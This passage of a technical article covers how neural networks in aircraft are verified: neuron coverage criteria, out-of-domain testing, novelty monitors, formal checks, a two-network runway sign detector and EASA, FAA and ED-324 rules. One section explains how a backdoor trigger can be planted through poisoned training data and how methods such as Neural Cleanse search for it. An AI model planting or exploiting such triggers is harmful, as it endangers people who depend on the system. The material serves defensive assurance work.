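| Sign–value | Switches, while no other neuron in its layer does | Changes greatly in value without switching |
| Value–value | Changes in value, while no neuron in its layer switches | Changes greatly in value without switching |

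Developers have to decide what counts as a large change. Sun and colleagues used a factor of 2 for sign–value coverage and 5 for value–value coverage in their experiments.

Their example of sign–sign coverage uses a small network with three neurons, *a*, *b* and *c*, in one layer and a decision neuron in the next. The decision neuron computes 2*a* − 7*b* + *c*, then sets any negative result to zero.

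| Input | *a* | *b* | *c* | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | inactive | 0.8, active |
| (0, −1) | inactive | 2 | inactive | −14, inactive |

Neuron *a* and the decision neuron both switch off. Neuron *b* counts as active for both inputs, because a value of exactly 0 is active by definition. The two inputs therefore cover the pair formed by *a* and the decision neuron.

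But *b* caused the switch. If *a* alone had fallen to 0, the decision neuron's value would have been 0, which still counts as active. It became negative because *b* rose from 0 to 2 and contributed −14. In conventional MC/DC, the other conditions stay fixed, so the tester knows which condition changed the outcome. Sign–sign coverage only requires the other neurons not to switch, so their values can still change a great deal.

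Sun and colleagues tried the criteria on ten small networks that classify digits. Their program generated tests that covered 87% to 100% of the pairs for sign–sign coverage. Of the test pairs, 6% to 19% contained an adversarial example, an image that differs only slightly from a correctly classified one but gets a different answer. The researchers counted these as bugs.

### Whether coverage leads to faults

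The programs that generated the tests behind results like these also searched for small input changes that alter the network's output. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that this search, rather than high coverage, probably explained the faults found.

An experiment by Pei and colleagues partly separates the two effects. Their program alters images until several networks disagree, and it can also try to activate unused neurons. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding the coverage goal raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point. With that goal, the program found about 12% fewer disagreements, although the altered images differed more from the originals.

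Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, including two that steer a car. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of adversarial examples found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. In *Exploring the Connection Between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) maximised neuron coverage during training and found no clear correlation with resistance to adversarial attacks.

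*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested older and newer coverage criteria on language models and found them still weak at detecting errors. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless random changes, which suggests that the criteria mostly respond to novelty. They were better at reflecting how varied the inputs were, and did so correctly in 26 of 33 configurations. The figures may differ for image networks.

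Kim and colleagues object to how researchers have judged these measures, including in studies with unfavourable results. Most studies count only adversarial examples as faults, although a network can also fail on ordinary images or because a developer made a mistake in training it. Coverage and fault detection also need not rise together, because a test set of hard cases may find many faults while covering little of a network's normal behaviour. Kim and colleagues recommend judging the measures against many kinds of fault, preferably real ones.

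Even a measure that predicted faults well would not replace structural coverage for finding unrequested functions, because a person can read a line of code that the tests missed but usually can't interpret a missed neuron in the same way. In the tape detector, an untaped suitcase also produces exactly the same hidden values as empty pavement, (0, 1), so any measure that uses only the hidden neurons treats the missed suitcase as a case the tests have already covered.

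Ashmore and Banks see several uses for neuron measures, though not as a replacement for conventional coverage. Developers could use them to decide whether more training images are worth collecting, to generate extra images, or to compare the training and test images by how the network responds to them. If two networks perform equally well, developers could choose the one that the tests cover better. They could also record normal patterns of activity and check for deviations in service.

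In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation for the aerospace company Collins, Cofer (2023) says structural coverage metrics "don't work" for neural networks, because 100% coverage is too easy to reach and reveals neither unintended behaviour nor missing requirements. Cofer instead looks for unintended behaviour between the training examples, in response to small disturbances, and near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD).

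### Tests outside the stated domain

The simplest substitute is to test situations that the requirement does not mention. Ashmore and Banks list four groups of inputs for such tests. For the taxiing aircraft, they might be:

- **Input:** anything the camera can produce, such as a picture of the hangar wall.
- **Operational:** anything the aircraft may meet in service, including painted lines, shadows and birds.
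- **Failure:** images affected by a fault elsewhere, such as a cracked lens or a frozen picture.
- **Adversarial:** images that somebody has altered to deceive the network.

Testers can expose the tape detector with two extra images, one of tape alone and one of a suitcase alone. More generally, they can add or remove one thing that appears in all the staged images, such as the tape, the support vehicle or the crew's footprints, and see whether the network's output changes when it shouldn't. This only works for things that somebody has already noticed in the images.

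Each of these tests also needs an expected result. For tape on empty pavement, the expected result follows from the limit on false alarms. For a cracked lens, the developers may first have to write a requirement, for example that the component shall report itself unavailable.

Pei and colleagues avoid the need for an expected result by comparing several networks trained for the same task. In one case, a network steered a car left around a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the program made the image slightly darker. Someone had to tell the program to vary the brightness, but did not have to think of that particular image. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make. If the developers train three networks on the taped images, all three may learn to respond to tape.

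### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach measures how much an image differs from the training images and flags the image if the difference is too large. Kim and colleagues describe surprise coverage, which applies this measurement to testing. It compares an image's neuron activity with the activity recorded during training, then checks whether the tests include images at many levels of difference. Cofer lists SCOD (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection) as a method for monitoring inputs.

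Such a detector can detect conditions that nobody listed. If all the training images show dry pavement, strong reflections on a wet taxiway may produce a high score. The developers can then collect images of wet taxiways and test the network on them. This testing is needed because the score does not show whether the network responds correctly. A network may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on one that looks familiar.

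In the tape detector, the untaped suitcase and the empty pavement have the same hidden values, so a monitor that checks those values would not flag the suitcase. A monitor that checks the inputs could flag it, but only if it checks *d* and *t* together, because *d* = 0.8 and *t* = 0 are each normal on their own. In a real image, the missing tape changes only a few pixels, and an ordinary change in the light may raise the monitor's score much more than that does.

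False warnings limit how sensitive the detector can be. If it wrongly flags 1% of normal images, it produces 60 warnings in a ten-minute taxi.

### Searching for hidden triggers

Someone with access to the training data could teach a network to respond to a particular mark. For example, they could add images of obstacles with a small yellow sticker and label them "clear". The network may then work normally until the sticker appears. This is called a backdoor, and ordinary requirement tests are unlikely to find it because none of the test images has the sticker.

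Ashmore and Banks cite Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that searches for such triggers. For each possible answer, it looks for the smallest patch that produces that answer when added to almost any image. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the others, somebody may have planted a trigger.

The method is harder to apply to an obstacle detector, which may have only two outputs, so there is little to compare. A small patch can also correctly cause an alert, because a distant suitcase is only 10 pixels wide. The search could find the tape, since the same strip causes an alert wherever the detector has learned to respond to it, but a person would still have to recognise that the patch shows tape rather than luggage. Searching for a patch that suppresses alerts is more useful, because nothing that small should prevent an alert for a large truck. The search may still miss triggers that are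 not patches, such as a particular colour of evening light.

Developers can also look for tampering in the training data. Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 1s and trained a network on it. They then generated images on which this network disagreed with one trained on the correct labels, and searched for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the relabelled images. A project that suspects tampering may not have clean data to train the second network.

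### Formal checks

Formal checks, like those on the ACAS Xu networks, can cover every input in a region, including those that no tester would think of. For image networks, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, discuss a property called local robustness. For an image *x* and a small limit *ε*, it requires that

*F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every image *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than *ε*.

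A violation reveals an instability, such as a slight change in brightness that makes the network miss an obstacle. But a network can be stable for the wrong reason. On the image of the taped suitcase, the tape detector still raises the alert for any *ε* below 0.5, because the alert continues as long as *t* is above 0.5. The suitcase detector still raises it only for *ε* below 0.3, because *d* starts at 0.8. The tape detector is therefore more robust by this measure, even though it ignores suitcases.

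A more relevant property would expose it at once: whenever *d* is above 0.5, the network shall give an alert. The untaped suitcase violates this. Engineers can write this property for the tiny network because *d* has a meaning, but they can't write an equivalent one for pixels. Because the tiny network has only two inputs, they could also skip the proof and test every combination in steps of 0.01, which takes 10,201 tests.

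Cofer reports a case from aviation in which engineers could write such properties. They used a formal tool called Marabou to check a collision-avoidance network that works from measurements rather than images. When two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as expected. When an intruder approached from the opposite direction at the minimum distance, it did not turn away. The check found this behaviour because somebody had chosen to examine that encounter, and a formal tool cannot make that choice itself.

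Some methods start from the network instead of a question, and look for patterns of active and inactive neurons that always lead to a certain output. Cofer calls this property inference. In the tape detector, "*h*₁ active, *h*₂ inactive" always leads to an alert. An engineer who collects all the images with this pattern might notice that they all contain tape. Studying these patterns is closer to reading the code than any coverage percentage is, but a large network has a vast number of them, and many will have no meaning a person can recognise.

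Network size also limits formal checks. Huang and colleagues found that existing methods either handled only small networks or gave approximate answers. In 2023, Cofer still considered perception the hardest application to verify, because the networks are large and requirements are lacking.

### Monitors in flight

If developers cannot find every unrequested behaviour before service, they can try to limit its effects. In a runtime assurance design, a simpler program monitors the network's output and switches to a backup when the output looks unsafe. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup each planned a manoeuvre. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the two plans and chose between them. One scenario used a deliberately defective network.

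This monitor works without information about why the network selected a bad manoeuvre, so it can catch behaviour that nobody foresaw, as long as the danger appears in the predicted paths. The monitor depends on the other aircraft's position, which that aircraft broadcasts by radio.

A monitor on the taxiing aircraft can reject an impossible bounding box or report that the camera has failed. But a suitcase does not broadcast its position, so the monitor can catch a missed suitcase only by detecting the suitcase itself. A radar could do this independently if the suitcase reflects enough of its signal. A duplicate network trained on the same taped images would probably miss the suitcase too.

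Cofer therefore suggests two starting points for neural networks in aircraft. One is Level D software, which developers can treat as a black box and test only against its requirements. The other is a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs, where developers can use formal methods or very dense testing to support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. An obstacle detector that works from camera images fits only the Level D option, and only if the safety assessment rates the effects of its failure as minor.

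## A runway sign detector assessed against DO-178C

The most detailed published attempt to apply DO-178C to a vision network involves a runway sign detector called the Runway Sign Classifier. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel developed a procedure for Level D in 2021 and applied it to the detector in 2022. By 2023, they and two co-authors had extended the work to Level C.

A forward-facing camera supplies the images, and a widely used network called YOLOv2 draws a box around each sign and labels it as a mandatory instruction (red background) or information (yellow). Ordinary text-recognition software reads the words inside the box, but the study covers only the network.

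In the 2022 case study, Dmitriev and colleagues describe three uses for the same network.

| Use | What the system does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot assistance | Sounds a signal and reads the sign aloud | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the crew of signs such as "do not enter" and brakes if they don't react | C |
| Autonomous taxiing | Supplies sign and position information to the software that controls the aircraft | B or A |

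The Level D study concerns pilot assistance, whose failure would have only a minor effect.

### Images and results

Dmitriev and colleagues found no public collection of airport sign images, so they made their own with the flight simulator FlightGear. A script moved the viewpoint around signs at four American airports, calculated each sign's bounding box and saved about 30 labelled images a minute. The final set had 500 images, split at random into 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. The team also hand-labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube.

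A detection counted as correct if the class was right and the box overlapped the labelled one by more than 50%. To pass, the network had to find at least 95% of the signs. The robustness tests used dark or hazy images, and images of objects that carry text but are not signs. If a sign was in poor visibility, the network passed by detecting it correctly or by reporting nothing. A network that never reported anything would therefore pass every robustness test but fail the normal ones.

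The network scored above 99% on the simulated and real test images together. If these contained about 200 signs, it missed at most one, which would support a miss rate below about 2.4% per image with 95% confidence, well within the permitted 5%. The 50 real images alone would not be enough, because even a perfect score on them would only support a miss rate below 5.8% at the same confidence.

How the team used the test images is a bigger weakness than how few there were. At first, the network did worse on the test images than on the validation images. Dmitriev and colleagues examined the failures, corrected faulty labels, enlarged the data set in steps from 100 to 500 images and retrained the network until it passed. Because the test results guided development, the final result is not an independent estimate of performance. The random split also probably put views of the same sign in both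 the training and test sets.

### Why Level D is easier

The 2021 procedure places training before the software development that DO-178C governs, so the frozen network enters that development as a finished design. Dmitriev and colleagues take this idea from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for engineers who design software as an executable model and write the code from it. A network with known weights is a long list of simple arithmetic that a programmer can code without further information, so it meets DO-178C's definition of a low-level requirement.

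Aravantinos and Diehl had put the training data, network architecture and learning configuration in that position. The trained network is more exact than any of these, but nobody can identify the weights that make it recognise a red sign. Developers therefore cannot trace the network to the high-level requirements or show that their tests cover everything it specifies.

At Level D, the tests need to cover only the high-level requirements, which are still written in ordinary sentences, and not the low-level requirements or the code. This argument avoids the problem of the unreadable network rather than solving it, and it would work for any black box whose failure has only minor effects.

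Dmitriev and colleagues also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C calls a parameter data item. They rejected this because developers would have to verify all behaviour resulting from the file's contents.

### Linking the test images to requirements

In the 2022 study, the team sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements they covered. Reviewers then confirmed that each requirement had test cases, including normal and robustness tests. Each requirement also had at least one real image.

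This is the weakest form of coverage, in which every requirement has a linked test. For example, one requirement calls for operation "under normal lighting conditions and with clear visibility" but gives no values, so almost any bright picture covers it. The analysis also counts the training images as part of the high-level requirements, but the coverage review checks only for tests of the written requirements.

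The 2023 study has more detailed data requirements: three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. Dmitriev and colleagues tagged each image with its conditions, and a tool produced a table of the images that belong to each requirement. For weather, the table lists:

| Weather | Images |
|---|---|
| Fair | 228 |
| Rain | 108 |
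| Fog | 96 |
| Snow | 48 |

These counts add up to 480, but the data set has 552 images, so at least 72 have no weather tag. The table is worth making because it lets a reviewer see this gap. It covers only single conditions, however. There are 1,296 combinations of conditions, and 552 images can cover at most 43% of them, although a project could reasonably exclude some, such as snow in San Diego.

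The fog and snow images also conflict with the functional requirements, which did not change between the studies and still call only for clear visibility. Either the fog images belong with the robustness tests, or the requirement should cover fog.

### The Level D objectives

The analysis covers 11 objectives for development and verification. It leaves out planning, configuration management and quality assurance, which work much the same for a network as for other software.

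| How the study dealt with them | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Carried out | Write the high-level requirements; review their accuracy and consistency; test that the code meets them; test its robustness; review test coverage |
| Met by definition, because one set of requirements serves for both system and software | Compliance with system requirements; traceability to them |
| Carried out in part | Pass derived requirements to the safety assessment |
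| Left out as conventional work | Software architecture; production and loading of the code; compatibility with the aircraft's computer |

The team was not working within an aircraft project, so it had no system requirements to trace to and classed every requirement as derived. It considered these requirements when choosing the assurance level but carried out no formal safety assessment. The tests ran on an ordinary PC. In *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a set of slides for the group preparing the new machine-learning standard, Schumann describes all Level D objectives as "satisfied or justified", which is fair as long as the reader notices that some were justified rather than satisfied.

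### What Level C adds

The network's unreadability becomes a problem at Level C, where developers have to verify and trace the low-level requirements and measure coverage. In *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) proposed addressing this by combining a change to the system architecture with additional checks specific to machine learning. The 2023 study applied this approach to the sign detector.

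DO-178C has 36 more objectives at Level C than at Level D. The 2023 analysis covers 20 of these and three from DO-331, and again leaves out source code and the supporting processes. The table groups all 23 by the kind of answer Dmitriev and colleagues give.

| Kind of answer | Number | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: people reviewed the written requirements | 3 | High-level requirements are verifiable and follow the project's standards; algorithms are accurate |
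| Reinterpreted: the network counts as the low-level requirements and architecture | 11 | These exist (1); they are correct and consistent, shown by testing the network (5); they follow standards, shown by peer review (2); the test cases, procedures and results are correct (3) |
| Reinterpreted: tests of the network stand in for tests of the final code | 4 | The code meets the low-level requirements and is robust; test procedures and results are correct |
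| Architecture: two networks and a monitor | 4 | Derived low-level requirements; traceability; coverage of low-level requirements; statement coverage |
| Not carried out | 1 | Coverage of data and control coupling |

The paper's summary lists 14 objectives as accomplished directly, four as covered at the level of the network and five as justified by architecture. But its detailed table lists only four as justified by architecture. According to the table, conventional methods would work for data and control coupling, but the study did not apply them.

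Eleven of the 14 "direct" answers depend on accepting a trained network as a set of requirements. This departs least from the standard where testing replaces review, because a test shows whether the network finds signs. It is less convincing for the peer review against standards, because reviewers can check the type and number of layers but cannot tell what the weights do.

The entries on coverage show most clearly where DO-178C and the network fail to fit.

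| What the tests must cover | The answer |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements (also at Level D) | Reviewers confirmed that each requirement has normal and robustness tests. |
| Low-level requirements | There are "no relevant metrics" for the network. The two networks and the monitor justify the objective. |
| Statements in the code | The measure is not representative, and the study did not apply it. The architecture justifies the objective. |
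| Data and control coupling | Conventional methods would work. The study did not include them. |

The team could have met the statement coverage objective literally, since a single image may execute all the code. They declined to claim credit for it because the coverage figure would be meaningless, so another method is still needed to fulfill the objective's purpose.

### Two different networks

MathWorks' *Verify an Airborne Deep Learning System* explains that under ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems, developers may lower the assurance level of each component if two or more dissimilar components perform a function independently. Two Level D networks can then serve a Level C system.

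| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Type | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes likely places and then classifies them |
| Main part | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Training images | FlightGear | X-Plane, another simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Developers | One group of people | Different people |

The requirements also call for different electronic hardware, but the study tested only the networks and did not install them in aircraft equipment.

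A safety monitor compares the two networks' outputs. If both networks report the same class and their boxes have an intersection over union of at least 0.32, the monitor passes on the first network's result. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. Two boxes of equal size reach 0.32 when they share a little under half their area. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

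The design defends well against mistakes that only one network makes. Suppose FlightGear draws the same odd shadow beside every sign and the first network learns to look for the shadow. X-Plane probably doesn't draw it, so the second network learns something else, and the two disagree on a real taxiway. The monitor can then keep the result from reaching the crew as valid information, but it doesn't find the unrequested behaviour or show that tests covered it.

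The two-network design offers much less protection against problems that affect both networks. They share a camera, so glare or dirt on the lens affects both. They also share requirements, and the data requirements name only three airports, all American, so both might fail on an unfamiliar style of sign elsewhere.

### When both networks miss the same sign

Suppose each network misses 5% of signs, the most its requirement allows. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss the same 0.25% of signs (0.05 × 0.05).

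Now suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 signs have a low sun behind them. Each network misses 410 of these and 90 of the other 9,000, which is still 5% overall. Even if the networks' errors are unrelated within each kind of light, both networks miss about 168 of the low-sun signs and one of the others, for a total of 169. That is almost seven times the figure for independent networks.

More generally, if both networks have a miss rate of *p* and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses,

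P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

The low-sun example has a correlation of about 0.3. The next table shows results for 10,000 signs at other correlations. When both networks miss a sign, their outputs match, so the monitor treats "no sign" as a valid result.

| Correlation | Both miss, output marked valid | One misses, output marked invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 950 |
| 0.1 | 73 | 855 |
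| 0.3 | 168 | 665 |
| 0.6 | 310 | 380 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 |

A single network would miss 500 signs without any indication. Two independent networks would reduce that to 25, but the monitor would also suppress correct detections of the 950 signs that only one network detects, leaving 975 signs without a valid warning. This may be acceptable if the crew notices the invalid flag and looks out for signs. A monitor that warned when either network detected a sign would recover the 950, but it would also pass on both networks' false alarms.

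The table also shows why agreement is poor evidence of independence. Two independent networks that each miss 5% of signs disagree on 9.5% of them, which would fall short of the 95% availability target. Networks that fail together agree more often, so they look better by that measure.

### Evidence of independence

Dmitriev and colleagues measured how closely the two networks' boxes matched on the FlightGear test images and found an average intersection over union of 0.66. They fitted a curve to the values and argued that its shape was consistent with dissimilar networks. They give a standard deviation of 0.54, but the stated curve has one of about 0.15. The study measures agreement about where a sign is but does not report how often both networks miss the same sign. There were few failures to count, since the second network scored 100% on its test images.

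Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured shared errors directly in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*. They trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and tiny photographs. When both networks used the same training data, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Separate training data reduced these correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. If this held for sign detectors, using two simulators would matter more than choosing Faster R-CNN.

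Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks specifically to make different errors. They could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks got worse. Showing that the correlation is low enough also takes about as many test cases as measuring the combined failure rate directly, so using a second network doesn't reduce the testing needed.

Those experiments used simple classifiers. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and compared all 21 pairs of seven networks. They counted missed objects and false detections as errors. For each pair, they report how often both networks were wrong and how often at least one was. These two shares add up to the sum of the networks' error rates, and that sum sets an upper limit on how often both networks would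 be expected to be wrong if their errors were independent.

| Pair | Both wrong | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | at most 3.9% |
| YOLOv8n and RetinaNet | 10.0% | at most 2.9% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | at most 4.1% |

For YOLOv8n and RetinaNet, for example, the shares are 10.0% and 23.9%, so the average error rate is about 16.9% and its square is 2.9%. This pair somewhat resembles the sign detector's, since RetinaNet uses the same kind of 50-layer network as the Faster R-CNN. FCOS and SSD had the fewest joint errors of all 21 pairs, but still almost twice the limit for independence. The figures may even understate the overlap in the networks' misses, because they also count false detections, and two detectors rarely report the same false object.

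Adding a different network helped more than adding a second camera. YOLOv8n alone was wrong about 19.4% of objects. With a second camera 30 centimetres to the side, it was wrong about 15.5% in both views. When a different network, RT-DETR, was run on the original image, both networks were wrong about 9.6%. Two cameras so close together face much the same glare, so these results are little evidence of what adding radar would do.

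These results make it a poor default to assume that the two networks' errors are independent, although they do not give the correlation for the runway sign detector. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) had already called it a challenge to provide dissimilar machine-learning solutions and to estimate how well they prevent common faults. A Level C project would need to run both networks on the same signs, count the signs that both miss, and set a limit on these joint misses in the safety assessment.

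### A research study, not an approved system

The title of the 2023 paper calls the sign detector "certifiable", but Dmitriev and colleagues describe the system as hypothetical and independent of any aircraft project. They trained and tested two networks, built a monitor and showed how a developer might meet the objectives. None of the three studies reports an application for approval, and no authority had to decide whether those methods were good enough. The autonomous version remained future work.

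The team's 2024 safety assessment of an emergency braking system, which Pai revised in 2025, included failure probabilities, which the sign detector studies lacked. MathWorks has published a worked example based on the sign detector that compares newer YOLO versions, generates code for the network and adds a monitor for unfamiliar images.

Other groups have continued with both low- and high-criticality functions. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) combines manual and automated checks into a measure of confidence, and applies them to a YOLOv8 network that distinguishes military from civilian vehicles in images from surveillance aircraft. In July 2026, the FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* addressed a Level A function using an assurance method called Overarching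 Properties.

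## What aviation authorities accept as evidence

Dmitriev and colleagues decided that tests of a trained network may replace a review of low-level requirements. A company that wants to install such a network in an aircraft must persuade the authority to accept this, and should do so before paying for the tests.

### Agreeing on a method

Under DO-178C, an applicant writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which explains how the project will meet the standard's objectives. The plan can mostly follow the standard for conventional software, but for a neural network the applicant has to propose new kinds of evidence. The FAA records its decision on that evidence separately in an issue paper, and EASA does so in a certification review item or a special condition.

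*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes one such agreement. Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, replaced an algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots with a small neural network that needs much less computing. The company deliberately chose a Level D function, in which the pilot always makes the decision. It sent the FAA a white paper on the network's design and ODD, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The company and the FAA agreed how this evidence could meet the regulations, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. The issue paper covers only the method, so the product still needs its own approval.

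In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends early, non-binding technical talks. Before discussing approval routes, authorities should ask for the intended function, the operating limits, the human's role, the data sources, the validation evidence and the plans for monitoring in service.

For the taxiing aircraft, the project may be feasible only if the authority accepts simulation as evidence, because nearly all of the roughly 15,000 test encounters would have to come from a simulator. If the authority gives credit only for staged approaches, the developers need a different design, perhaps with a second sensor. They should find out what the authority will accept before they build the simulator.

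### What stays under DO-178C

Much of a machine-learnt component is ordinary software, including the inference code, which is the program that runs the frozen network on the aircraft.

| Part | What DO-178C evidence can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | The code crops and resizes images as specified. | Whether the obstacle is still visible afterwards |
| Inference code | The code does the network's arithmetic correctly, in time and within memory. | Whether that arithmetic detects obstacles |
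| Post-processing | The code confirms an obstacle after 6 detections in 12 images. | Whether the network supplies those detections |

The pre-processing row is important. The network in the July 2026 FAA report on runway alignment receives only 128 numbers per image. Software produces them by dividing a grey picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and averaging the 16 brightest pixels in each. A programmer can code this step from a written requirement, and a tester can check it exactly.

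Suppose the taxiing aircraft's developers applied the same step to their full camera image. A dark 10-by-10-pixel suitcase would fill at most 100 of the 256 pixels in a square. The 16 brightest pixels would then all be pavement, and the suitcase would disappear. The code would pass every DO-178C test, even though the network could not detect the suitcase.

Converting a network to run on the aircraft's computer needs similar care. Developers often train a network on powerful machines and then store its weights at lower precision to save memory. If this raised the per-image miss rate from 10% to 13%, Pai's braking system would no longer meet its safety target, even if every line of inference code met its requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers can't check item by item how closely the installed network matches the trained one, so they have to assess this after integration.

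### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and tests up the right. In two joint projects between 2019 and 2021, EASA and Daedalean added a second V for data and training, making a W. Cima and colleagues describe the steps. DO-178C has no one-to-one equivalent for them, so the table's last column gives only the nearest counterpart.

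| Step | What developers do | Nearest counterpart in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Write the requirements for the learnt component | High-level requirements and their review |
| Data management | Collect, label and process the images | None |
| Learning process management | Choose the performance measures, candidate networks and training tools | Planning and design standards |
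| Model training | Train and compare networks, then select one | Low-level requirements, if the frozen network counts as such |
| Learning process verification | Evaluate the selected network on test data and study its failures | Review of low-level requirements, replaced by testing |
| Model implementation | Convert the network for the aircraft's computer | Coding and integration |
| Inference model verification and integration | Check timing, memory use and performance on that computer | Tests against requirements, and structural coverage |
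| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data match the requirements and that developers used them correctly | Independent review; part of requirements coverage analysis |
| Requirements verification | Check that the system meets its requirements | High-level tests; mostly a system-level task |

Cima and colleagues assign the first and last steps to ARP4754A. Structural coverage still applies to the inference code, but the independent data check comes closer to achieving the purpose of structural coverage, because a gap in the images can reveal a condition that nobody considered.

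The FAA also examined the W-shaped process with Daedalean, using a neural network that guides small aircraft to a runway. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that in flight tests, the system found runways from its training data as well as new ones. The project was research to inform policy and did not lead the FAA to adopt the process as a rule.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

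EASA's concept paper of 2024 turns these steps into objectives for what it calls learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain several that bear directly on testing:

- **DM-07 and DM-08:** Define requirements for data quality, such as completeness and correct labels, and verify the data against them.
- **LM-02 and LM-05:** Choose performance measures and evaluate the network on independent data that reflect its operating conditions.
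- **LM-04:** Give a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs.
- **LM-06:** Show that conversion for the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade the network.

LM-04 is the most mathematical. One way to obtain a bound is from the training data, with an allowance for all the networks that training could have selected. In a simple version, if the weights take up *b* bits in total, the number of independent training images must satisfy

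*n* ≥ (ln(2 ÷ δ) + *b* × ln 2) ÷ (2ε²).

For a network with a million 32-bit weights and Pai's values of ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, this gives about 77 billion images. With an independent test set, the network is already fixed before testing, so the term with *b* disappears and 26,393 images are enough. More refined training bounds require fewer than 77 billion images, but an independent test set is usually the practical choice.

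Under the concept paper, the data should also suit the intended operating domain and leave no critical gaps in it. However, Werner and colleagues note that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools or methods to use to meet the objectives. Applicants therefore have to justify their choice of bands and combinations to EASA.

EASA will initially accept only applications whose learnt components are Level C or lower and were trained offline with labelled data. It also won't lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is part of a larger system. An applicant might still be able to justify a lower level by using independent, dissimilar networks, but should get EASA's agreement before using two Level D networks in a Level C system, as in the sign detector study.

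The rules are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in response to the EU's AI Act. It contains detailed specifications for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan reports that a second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. The June 2026 draft of the concept paper's third issue adds reinforcement learning (training by reward) and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

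In its 2026 paper, EASA accepts that requirements passed down from system to software may not fully describe a learnt component's behaviour. It also proposes that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that the tool works, if people independently verify all of its output. Otherwise, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk. For the taxiing aircraft, this could apply to a program that labels the test images automatically.

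### ED-324/ARP6983

ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, would give both authorities a common standard for learnt components. A joint EUROCAE and SAE group has worked on it since the group was formed in 2019. The first version will cover only frozen networks trained on labelled data, up to Level C. It leaves out human factors and information security.

Developers start with the usual hazard assessment. If the result is Level A or B, they cannot use the standard. Otherwise they define a "machine learning constituent", the draft's term for one or more networks and the data processing they need. They then:

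1. write requirements for the constituent and check that these are correct and complete
2. set quality criteria for the data, collect and prepare them, and divide them into training, validation and test sets
3. train a network
4. verify the data, the data processing and the trained network against their requirements.

After that, the network goes to software developers under DO-178C or to hardware developers under the equivalent hardware standard, DO-254, and neither standard changes. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A missed obstacle therefore doesn't necessarily mean the software is faulty, as long as the miss rate stays within its limit.

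An overall coverage figure can mislead because some requirements apply to the data rather than to the network's performance. A requirement for 1,000 images with low sun is met once the dataset contains them, regardless of how the network performs on them. If a project has 30 data requirements and 10 performance requirements, it can report 75% coverage before anyone runs the network.

The draft has taken longer than planned. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, when the group still hoped to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027. Until the standard is published and the authorities recognise it, applicants can borrow its ideas but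 cannot rely on it as an accepted means of compliance.

### The FAA's position

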